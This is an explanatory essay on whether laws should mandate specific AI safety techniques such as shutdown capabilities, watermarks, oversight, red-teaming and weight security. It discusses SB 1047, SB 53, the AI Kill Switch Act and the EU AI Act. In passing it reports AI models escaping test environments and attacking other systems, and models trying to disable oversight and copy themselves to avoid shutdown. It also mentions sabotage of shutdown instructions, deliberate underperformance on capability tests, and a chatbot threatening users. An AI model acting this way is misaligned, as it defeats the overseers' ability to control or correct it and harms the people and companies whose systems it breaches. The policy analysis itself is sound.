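# Laws that require particular AI safety techniques, and the risk of locking in immature methods

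## What it means for a law to require a particular safety technique

AI safety techniques are methods for reducing the harm AI systems can cause. Five now appear in laws and bills in the United States and the European Union. A shutdown capability lets an operator stop a system. A watermark is a machine-detectable signal in AI-generated content that shows where the content came from. Human oversight lets a person watch a system and correct it. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model.

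Several of these techniques barely existed when people first proposed writing them into law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested an early set of safety standards for the most capable models. It also listed stricter candidates, including a duty to use the best available methods for making models behave as intended, and described these practices as "nascent". The EU still enacted its AI Act in June 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same year, which would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Since then, the dispute has been about whether a law should name a technique while researchers are still working out how well it performs.

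### Four kinds of rule

A common way to classify safety rules comes from the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study of high-hazard industries. A rule can require a means or an end, and it can address one contributor to a problem or the problem as a whole. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of rule.

A technique mandate is a legal rule that requires a particular means of reducing risk, not only a result. In other industries, regulators order firms to install a certain type of valve or to build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel. Inspectors can easily check whether a firm has complied, but the firm has to keep fitting the same valve even after someone invents a better one, unless it gets a waiver or the rule is repealed.

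A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the regulated firm decide how to achieve it. For example, the firm may have to keep sulphur dioxide below a given level, or show that everyone can leave a building within a given time. Such a rule depends on how well the result can be measured. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think a regulator can reasonably test an AI-assisted car brake the way it tests any other brake. They expect more difficulty with general-purpose models, because people use them in so many different ways.

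A management-based rule requires a firm to plan, document and follow its own risk controls. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguished these rules, which govern a firm's planning, from technique mandates, which govern what it does, and performance standards, which govern the results. Their examples include the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules for meat and poultry plants. Each plant has to find the points in its process where it can control contamination, set its own limit for each point, and keep records. Inspectors can read the plan and records and take their own samples. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this approach suits industries where firms differ greatly and regulators struggle to measure results.

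Liability makes the firm pay if harm occurs, without prescribing steps in advance. The National Academies group liability with general duties, such as US employers' duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or advance regulation suits a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether that party would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

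### One aim, drafted four ways

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent the theft of model weights. It could write any of the following clauses, which are invented for illustration.

The rule "A developer shall encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only inside secure hardware that blocks copying" is a technique mandate. The regulator checks that the encryption is on and that the hardware is of the right type. A developer passes even if thieves have found a flaw in that hardware, and a developer with better protection still has to use the required method.

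A law might say that "a developer shall ensure that an accredited team of ten attackers, given sixty days, cannot copy the weights." This is a performance standard, because the regulator checks the result of the trial and lets the developer choose any defence. But nobody can measure theft directly, the way a factory measures its sulphur dioxide emissions, so a staged attack has to stand in for a real one. A pass shows only that one team failed in sixty days, and a foreign intelligence service would have more people and more time.

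*A developer shall identify the routes by which someone could steal the weights, choose controls for each route, follow them, and review the plan every six months.* Under this management-based rule, the regulator checks that the plan exists, that it covers the obvious routes, and that the firm's logs show it followed the plan. The regulator needs staff who can tell a serious plan from one that is only long, and the National Academies list a shortage of such expertise among the usual weaknesses of this kind of rule.

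*A developer shall pay for harm that results from the theft of its weights.* Under this rule, the regulator checks nothing beforehand, and after a theft a court has to decide whether the stolen model caused the harm. Shavell's factors give mixed support for this rule. The developer knows its own systems better than any agency does, which favours liability. But the damage could exceed what the developer can pay, and victims may never learn whose model the attacker used, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter less than it should.

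### Capabilities, methods and voluntary codes

In practice the four kinds form a range, and rules often fall between them. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the US budget office, which considers the term "performance standard" misleading when firms have only one feasible way to meet the rule. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, gives an example from the 1988 court case *Wood v. General Motors*: a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule that cars must have lights. Drafters can also bring a technique mandate closer to a performance standard by adding an equivalence clause, which lets a firm use another method if it shows that the method works at least as well.

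Whether a rule counts as a technique mandate also depends on how one describes its goal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies that sell access to the largest AI systems to maintain a "technical capability" to stop a system from producing output, to cut off its users and to shut it down. The sponsor's draft of July 2026 names no method, so a company could write a software command or cut the power to its servers. The bill is a technique mandate if the goal is to prevent disasters, because shutdown is one of several ways to do that, but it leaves the means open if the goal is to be able to shut a system down. A law that specified a certain hardware switch would be a technique mandate under either description, and new hardware could make it obsolete.

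A law that requires a capability leaves more choice about how to comply than one that requires a named method, but it can also be vaguer. The July draft includes no test of whether the shutdown capability works and no time limit for the shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security, which would write the detailed rules, would have to set both.

Having a capability, using it and disclosing whether one has it are also separate duties. Under the federal bill, a company would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the required capability and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to use it. In July 2025, a California legislative committee proposed a much weaker requirement in amendments to SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The analysis in the California Assembly Committee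 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) makes clear that they would not have needed the ability to do so, and a developer without it could have complied by disclosing that.

The National Academies reserve the word "regulation" for binding commands, which excludes voluntary guidelines. Yet a voluntary text can come close to binding when it becomes the usual proof of compliance. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail, and a company may rely on the code to show that it meets those duties. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, have a stronger effect. Once the European Commission cites one, firms that follow it are presumed to comply. Both the code and the standards are optional, but a company that uses neither has to build its own case for compliance, and most compliance departments will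 prefer to use an existing one. A technique can therefore become standard practice without any legislator having voted to require it.

The AI Kill Switch Act could lead to the same arrangement. It would give the Department 180 days from enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, three months longer than it would have for the binding rules. An auditor who needed criteria to judge a company's shutdown capability would probably use those standards.

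### The five techniques in current law

| Technique | Main law or bill | Requirement in brief | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), United States | Keep the ability to shut down the largest commercial systems | Bill, in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Watermarking | AI Transparency Act (SB 942), California | Put a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio | Enacted September 2024; a 2025 amendment set August 2026 as the start date |
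| Human oversight | AI Act, Article 14, European Union | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Enacted June 2024; the Act takes effect in stages |
| Red-teaming | AI Act, Article 55, European Union | Carry out adversarial tests on the most capable general-purpose models | Enacted June 2024; applicable since August 2025 |
| Weight security | SB 53, California | Publish an account of how the developer secures its weights | Enacted September 2025; in force since January 2026 |

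SB 53 lets developers choose their own security controls but requires them to describe those controls publicly, so it is a management-based rule rather than a technique mandate. Article 55 requires a specific practice, adversarial testing, but leaves much of the procedure open.

Legislators have had more success with the looser forms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while those closer to what companies already did had become law. None of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had a shutdown requirement like SB 1047's. Illinois was the exception, as it had just approved a bill requiring outside evaluation of models, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped.

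The federal shutdown bill came a month after that comparison ended, so the idea has more support than CSIS could have known at the time. The bill is still far from becoming law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was in committee at the end of November and that Lieu, its sponsor, hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends.

### How to judge whether a technique works

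Efficacy is how much a technique reduces the harm it is meant to reduce, under the conditions in which people use it. Four questions help to establish it.

Whether a technique has been tested on current systems matters because developers replace their models quickly, and a result from an older or smaller model may not carry over. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that took more than $100 million in computing to develop, so an experiment on a small research model is weak evidence about what those systems would do.

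Has anyone tested the technique against opponents who adapt? People who steal model weights or strip out watermarks change their methods once they learn what the defence is, whereas the pressure and corrosion that pipeline steel must withstand don't change in response to the engineer's choice of steel. With shutdown, the opponent may be the AI system itself, so the federal bill lists sabotage of a shutdown instruction among the incidents a company must report.

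A safety technique can work in a trial and still fail in real use. Coglianese and Crum describe a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, in which a self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing the street 5.6 seconds before impact but could not tell what she was. A human driver was in the car to take over in exactly that situation, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone. The car formally had human oversight, and a trial with an alert driver who knew she was being tested would have made that oversight look much more effective.

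A law that requires a particular technique may reduce only a proxy for harm, rather than the harm itself. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. Every developer could comply and discrimination could still continue, because a model can learn to discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. The same problem can arise with the five techniques. The share of AI-generated images that carry a watermark is easy to count, but the harm depends on how many people unmarked images deceive. A red team can report how many flaws it found without anyone knowing how many remain.

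### Lock-in and the questions that divide the views

Lock-in occurs when firms keep using a method after a better one is available, because switching has become costly or unlawful. If a weak method survives because nobody has found a better one, the problem is a shortage of good methods, which repealing the rule would not fix. The old rule also does little damage if a better method exists and firms can adopt it freely.

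Laws can also go out of date without locking anyone into a method. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, examined rules that identify powerful models by how much computation was used to train them, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. By then, developers had also begun to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering, and a threshold based on training could miss those gains. Caputo concluded that "overspecification can prove a trap", though he conceded in the same passage that rules need some specificity to mean anything. His example concerns which models a law covers. Requiring a particular technique raises a similar worry, but a firm may also have to keep paying for a method that is no longer the best.

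Some people favour requiring specific techniques now, others would keep techniques out of legislation, and a third group would set the duty in law and leave the choice of method open. They disagree on whether the techniques work, whether mandates stop practice from changing, and whether legislators and agencies can revise mandates in time.

The risk of requiring a particular technique depends on how quickly the rule can be revised. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security renew its shutdown rules every year. If agencies can keep to such a schedule, a mandate for a mediocre technique does limited damage before someone corrects it. If revision takes ten years, requiring even a technique that works well today is risky, because the rule will still be in force long after the systems it was written for are no longer in use.

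## The case for requiring specific techniques now

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that its approach was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" in a message later quoted by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to write new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites, among other reasons, apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols.

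The case for requiring specific techniques now has five premises. First, nobody can undo a catastrophe, so rules must be in place before one happens. Second, companies in a commercial race will not take costly precautions unless their rivals do too. Third, regulators can check whether a company uses a named technique more easily than they can measure an outcome. Fourth, some techniques are cheap and help even if they are imperfect. Fifth, a legal requirement creates demand, data and expertise that improve the technique over time. The first two premises would support any binding rule, including a performance standard, so the case for naming a technique in law also depends on the other three.

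### Acting before a catastrophe

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act point to an incident from mid-2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took the incident as a warning to the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not estimate how likely this was.

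If he is even roughly right about the dates, ordinary legislation may come too late. California bills usually take effect the following January unless legislators use a special route, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

Without a suitable law, officials may also improvise. Lieu's office says the Department of Commerce had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers it a serious problem for the government to rely on powers not designed for such systems and to give the company no due process. It wants legislation as soon as possible.

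*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the fullest argument against waiting for more evidence. It argues that a clean record can mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights led engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. It also argues that the evidence on AI is skewed, because companies fund much of the research and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Regulators may wait indefinitely for evidence that companies have no reason to release.

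Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how developers work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue that process rules should come early because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

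This argument gives less support to technique mandates than it first appears to. A duty to encrypt model weights in particular hardware governs how developers work, so it fits the paper's definition of process regulation. But the paper argues that such rules do little harm because, at worst, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. A company that has to buy and install particular hardware faces a larger cost, and it may be stuck with the wrong hardware. The paper's list of fifteen measures is mostly documentation. Developers would have to record whether they had a shutdown procedure and describe their security in general terms, but the list doesn't require them to have either. The exception is labelling AI-generated content, for which the list names watermarks, metadata and notices.

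In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's risks would take or how best to test for them. He worried that laws written then could impose pointless duties and miss the main dangers, so his company, Anthropic, supported disclosure rules instead. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

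Evidence of a danger doesn't show that a particular remedy works. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk (quoted in Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

### Companies in a race

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If one of them lowers its precautions, another can release an equally risky model and truthfully report that it adds little to the existing danger. Standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

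Amodei believes commercial pressure can produce such a race to the bottom, but he also describes how hiring can push companies the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If so, companies will adopt some precautions without a law. The case for a legal requirement is stronger for measures that delay a product or give a rival an advantage. Amodei thinks some of the coordination needed to slow development will require government support.

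Amodei has an obvious interest in the matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous and that regulation changes what companies find profitable, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slow everyone down could benefit the leading company. That is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to write them, but it doesn't refute the premise he and Karpf share.

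### Why name a technique?

Company policies are hard to enforce partly because their commitments are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development. An inspector could not show that a company had broken a promise to consider something. A law that requires a specific capability, such as shutting a model down, is easier to enforce because an inspector can ask the company to demonstrate it. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, supports the AI Kill Switch Act because no existing law guarantees that companies can shut their models down.

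The check is only as good as the technique, though. A model that shuts down during an inspection may not do so during an attack. Regulators could also check companies' conduct closely without a law that names a technique, if a proposal by Amodei works. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, to see whether the companies are keeping their safety commitments. Some bank supervisors work this way.

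Supporters of the federal bill also argue that shutdown systems are good for business. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares them to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast. He expects developers that can monitor and stop their agents to release products sooner and win customers. The endorsements that Lieu's office published contain no estimate of the cost. The business argument is also in tension with the premise that competition discourages companies from building these systems, because companies would not need a law to make them build something that wins customers. Both can be true if the benefits arrive late or go mostly to the public. A shutdown system could cost much less than the damage it prevents and still cost more than a company wants to spend while its rivals spend nothing.

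It is less clear whether an imperfect version would help much. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, supports the bill partly because advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to other servers to avoid being shut down. This behavior is a good reason to want an off switch, but it is also a reason to doubt that a simple one would work on the systems that most need it.

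Requirements could improve safety techniques by making developers document the dangers they find. Casper and colleagues describe legal advice that warns companies against writing these dangers down, since an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Mandatory documentation means companies have to record them anyway. If courts could then compare one developer's records with those of its peers, each would have a reason to keep up with the best. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require reports and preserved technical records after incidents, so that engineers could find out why a shutdown had failed.

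All of this would produce general knowledge about safety, but a management-based rule could produce much of it too. To improve a particular technique, a law also has to create demand for better versions and let companies adopt them. Pollution regulators have tried something similar through technology forcing, where they set a requirement that current methods cannot meet.

The claims about checking, cost and improvement can therefore be true of one technique and false of another. Researchers can test whether a watermark survives editing, or whether a model shuts down on command. AI mandates are too new to show whether legal requirements improve techniques over the long run, but rules on pollution and vehicles have decades of results. Nobody can test the premise about catastrophe by letting one happen, so supporters have to rely on forecasts and smaller incidents.

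### What California's panel and Amodei would require

Newsom's order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that California released on 18 November 2026 with advice from a four-person expert panel. Its central position is that the state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies instead of letting them set their own, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of the recommendations listed in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost, concern testing, reporting and state powers. Only one clearly requires a technique.

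| Recommendation | Technique or process? |
|---|---|
| Developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency | Technique, with the method left open |
| Companies write verified protocols for containing and shutting down models | Process |
| Independent auditors test models during training, development and deployment | Process |
| The state licenses auditors and considers assigning them to companies | Process |
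| Companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days | Process |
| Developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development | Process |
| The state can order an immediate shutdown | Neither: an emergency power |
| The state can limit the use of AI to design AI | Neither: a limit on an activity |
| The state sets standards for safety, security and transparency | Depends on what the standards contain |

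The last row matters most for the future of technique mandates. A state standard for weight security could require a result or a specific method. CalMatters' list doesn't include watermarking or any particular control on weights, so the panel left most of that choice to whoever writes the standards. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority and incident reporting. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Newsom also wants Congress to adopt the recommendations or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling".

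Amodei's outline for federal legislation, published the same month, has even less to do with particular techniques. He proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the design of its successors, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He was more specific in his June essay, where he asked for strong security standards to protect model weights, regular red-teaming (a named practice), and attempts to break into the company's own systems.

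*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November outline has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist one.

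### Does an imperfect measure give false assurance?

A weak safeguard can do harm if people trust it. Beall's comparison with brakes illustrates this. Drivers who go faster because they have brakes are in more danger if the brakes are bad. A company that has passed a shutdown inspection might give its agents riskier work, and its customers might stop taking their own precautions.

Supporters can answer that the assurances the public now receives come from the companies themselves. Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary disclosure can deceive, because a company can choose the information that makes it look good. Moses goes further and says that companies' own risk reports have consistently underestimated threats. An imperfect test is better evidence than these assurances if a company can fail it and others can see the result.

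This answer is convincing only if the test is independent and a pass doesn't excuse the company from other precautions. California's panel took independence seriously. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to keep getting work. Having state officials assign the auditors would reduce that pressure. It is harder to settle how much a pass should excuse. Under SB 813, a California law that Newsom signed in September 2026, a voluntary audit counts as relevant evidence if someone later sues the developer, but does not decide the case. A careless audit could therefore mislead a court as well as the public.

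The federal bill is weaker on this point because a company could satisfy it with a shutdown system that no outsider has seen work, unless the detailed rules add a test.

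## The case against writing techniques into law

A better-drafted bill could address an untested shutdown system by requiring a test. Critics of technique mandates have a more basic objection, that legislators may require the wrong technique. They argue that researchers don't yet know which methods work, so legislators tend to choose methods that voters can picture. Companies then spend money and staff on those methods instead of better ones, and the law stays in force after the technology has changed. The largest companies, which know most about the technology, can also steer the details in their own favour.

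### Unsettled science

The dispute over California's SB 1047 produced some of the clearest statements of this view. In a July 2024 letter to a California Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) argued that researchers were still working out the best practices in AI safety. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting a policy that called for stricter precautions as models became more capable, yet the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. The state agency that SB 1047 would have created would have started with no experience building such models. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the state would "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes, and that rules written too early would lock the industry into poor practices.

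Newsom's (2024) veto message that September is weak support for keeping techniques out of law. He agreed that methods for reducing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", but most of his message was about which systems the law should cover. The bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, so he feared it would give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that it set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model. Neither objection is about requiring a particular technique. Newsom added that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe.

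SB 1047 was also less prescriptive than the debate about it suggests. It had some fixed requirements, including a shutdown capability, but its central rule was management-based and required each developer to write and follow its own safety protocol. In a second letter to Newsom, written in August 2024 after legislators had amended the bill, Anthropic (2024) said that the protocols were flexible and that their details were up to each company. But when it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic criticised SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

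Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) make this objection more systematically in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They ask whether engineers have an agreed way to do what a law requires, and whether the government has the capacity to write and enforce it. Many proposals relied on watermarks, for example, although experts disputed whether anyone could reliably watermark AI outputs, especially text. A rule that every AI system must explain its predictions would be hard to apply, because existing methods struggle to explain the most advanced systems and researchers disagree about which method to use. Adding explanations may also make a system less accurate. Guha and colleagues warn that a law that ignores these limits may be "window dressing" or may backfire.

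They were also sceptical about some of the dangers. They compared fears that chatbots would help people make biological weapons with a panic over synthetic biology in 2010, which came to little, and found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbots in a widely reported 2023 study. The apparent attempts cited in Newsom's 2026 order suggest that this comparison is now out of date. Evidence about a danger can change a lot in two years, so anyone who objects to a law because the evidence is thin has to keep checking it.

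The Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, has argued that two California bills on AI auditing came too early. In August 2025 it opposed AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, because AI auditing was "immature". A year later it called SB 813, which sets up state recognition of organisations that verify AI systems, "premature". Auditing methods still vary with the system and the risk, and BSA feared that the state would favour particular methods before anyone knew which were best. Governor Newsom signed both bills in September 2026.

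BSA has a point, because a state can't decide which auditors are competent without judging their methods. But BSA doesn't say in its letter how to tell when auditing is mature enough. Auditors also gain experience by auditing, so waiting could delay the maturity BSA wants to see first. Anthropic's version of the argument is easier to check because it included a rough date. In August 2024 the company told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established, as they are for aircraft and cars.

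### Visible methods and misdirected effort

In *A Moving Target*, written just after the US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, Leicht argues that lawmakers want to show voters they have dealt with a worry, either through results or through a remedy voters can easily understand. He uses this to explain why politicians get little credit for rules that take effect only when AI reaches a certain capability. The same incentive would lead them to favour an off switch, which anyone can understand, over better methods of testing models.

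There is some anecdotal support for this. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Newsom returned to the idea of a "kill switch" in response to growing public alarm. But the alarm followed incidents in which AI agents had left their test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and those incidents are also a good reason to want a shutdown capability. The recommendations California published two months later were mostly about more routine matters than shutdown.

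The claim that compliance displaces better work rests largely on Anthropic's experience with its own policies. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95% figure is illustrative, but Amodei says Anthropic has seen this happen several times. A legislature, which knows less about the models, could easily do worse and would find its list harder to change. An online essay, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, goes further, arguing that regulations "will almost certainly be misdirected". It relies on invented stories, which the writer presents more as illustrations of patterns than as predictions.

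Compliance displaces other safety work only if a company's safety budget is more or less fixed. A company might instead hire more safety staff, or reassign people who work on making its models more powerful. Anthropic made this argument in favour of SB 1047 in its August letter, saying that making companies write protocols, and letting courts consider those protocols after an accident, would push them to invest in the science of reducing risk. The objection that compliance displaces safety work is stronger when specialists are scarce, because a company can't quickly replace the few people who understand a new model's dangers if they are busy documenting minor ones.

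### Rules that outlive their systems

Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters began with rules for particular uses of AI, but when developers turned to powerful general-purpose models, the drafters added late provisions for them, including thresholds based on training computation and requirements to meet before release. Models then began to compute for longer while answering, as Caputo described, and developers began to release them in a series of updates. The thresholds and requirements fitted these changes badly, and the EU had to make further adjustments through its code of practice. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have become outdated in a similar way, because its computation thresholds would not have reliably identified the most advanced models.

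These cases, too, are mainly about which models a law covers. A duty to encrypt model weights would have made as much sense after each of those changes as before. Other techniques become outdated faster. For example, a required test designed for a chatbot that only answers questions would miss much of what can go wrong when an agent uses a computer by itself.

### Who writes a technical rule?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape a rule to serve their own interests instead of the public's. Technical rules are especially vulnerable because officials often depend on the companies for expertise. A company could recommend the method it already uses, which would cost it little and force its rivals to switch. It could also support a requirement too expensive for start-ups to meet. Guha and colleagues warn that even useful AI rules could strengthen the largest companies and reduce competition.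 *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) calls regulation necessary but opposes having Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Karpf objects to Amodei's role for similar reasons.

Big companies don't always welcome regulation. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Companies can use their influence to weaken or block a law. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom had faced heavy lobbying, and doubted that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were the real ones.

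Anthropic's influence is easier to trace. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop the proposed state agency from the bill and to give companies 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours. By August legislators had removed the agency but kept the 72-hour deadline. California's current law, SB 53, allows 15 days. This does not prove bad faith, and Anthropic may be right that a short deadline would distract people dealing with the incident. But California's expert panel has since recommended 48 hours, so the company's view was at least open to dispute.

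The alternatives to technique mandates are also vulnerable to capture. BSA prefers that companies assess their own impacts and run their own risk management programmes rather than face outside audits, and such rules leave a great deal to the companies. But Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both of the auditing laws that BSA opposed. Naming a technique in law gives lobbyists more to fight over during drafting, but it leaves companies less room to reinterpret their duties afterwards.

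### Waiting, regulating results and relying on liability

People who accept these criticisms often conflate three conclusions that rest on different arguments: that governments should not regulate yet, that they should regulate results, and that they should rely on liability.

Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if delay would do less harm than a bad rule. Few of these critics want to delay all regulation. BSA supports mandatory risk management for high-risk uses of AI. Leicht doesn't think anyone knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, but he opposed the moratorium and favours transparency rules in the meantime. Guha and colleagues would start with reports of harmful incidents and government oversight of private audits, which would help officials learn what the risks are.

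Regulating results avoids the danger of choosing the wrong technique, but someone still has to measure the results. Leicht doubts that current tests of AI capabilities are good enough to determine when a legal duty begins. Companies won't know whether the rule applies to them if the criterion is vague, and if it is precise, they can train a model to meet it or make the model underperform on purpose. A pass mark for safety would have much the same problem, so unsettled science is an argument against performance standards too.

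Anthropic's July 2024 proposal relied mainly on liability. Any company developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan. The state could punish the company for lying about the plan but would not decide what went into it. If the plan fell short of best practices and this materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic accepted that courts would not hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist's use of a laptop. It argued that AI developers are different because they can train their systems to refuse to help.

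Supporters of technique mandates reply that results are hard to measure and that liability applies only after harm occurs. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, said in a statement that the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions.

Critics can answer that the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do beforehand. Anthropic's proposal also let the state act early against imminent catastrophic risks. But the threat is weaker if the damage would exceed what a company could pay, as Shavell's analysis implies, and Leicht notes that liability law handles ordinary products better than AI agents, whose actions are harder to attribute to any one party. Courts would also still have to judge techniques, because they would have to decide after a catastrophe what the best practices had been. Companies would try to guess the answer in advance.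 BSA expects this under SB 813, where companies may feel obliged to buy a voluntary audit in case they are sued.

The critics' stronger argument is that legislators can't know whether a technique they require reduces the risk of catastrophe if nobody can measure its effect on that risk. This is a serious problem for techniques that depend on predictions about how future models will behave. It matters less for protecting model weights, because engineers can test a defence by attacking it.

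### Why Newsom and Anthropic changed course

California Governor Newsom and Anthropic both moved towards binding rules in 2026. When Newsom announced the November recommendations, he cited dozens of recent escapes from test environments and blamed the federal government for failing to act.

This meets some of the objections in Newsom's veto message. The incidents provide evidence of the dangers, and the proposed baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, not only those with the largest models. Newsom had also said in 2024 that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. But the incidents don't show which safety methods work. A model's escape from a test environment shows that the containment failed, and engineers still have to find a better method. The danger has outweighed Newsom's original concern about this, though the concern remains unanswered.

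Anthropic published its proposals for binding rules in June 2026, slightly ahead of the two to three years it had suggested in August 2024, by which time it had expected best practices to be better established. Yet in its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) says that the evaluation of advanced AI is still a young discipline and that no mature system of independent evaluators exists. The framework would nevertheless require developers to start using an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. Amodei explains the change by saying that the risks have become much clearer, so Anthropic has decided that the danger outweighs its earlier doubts.

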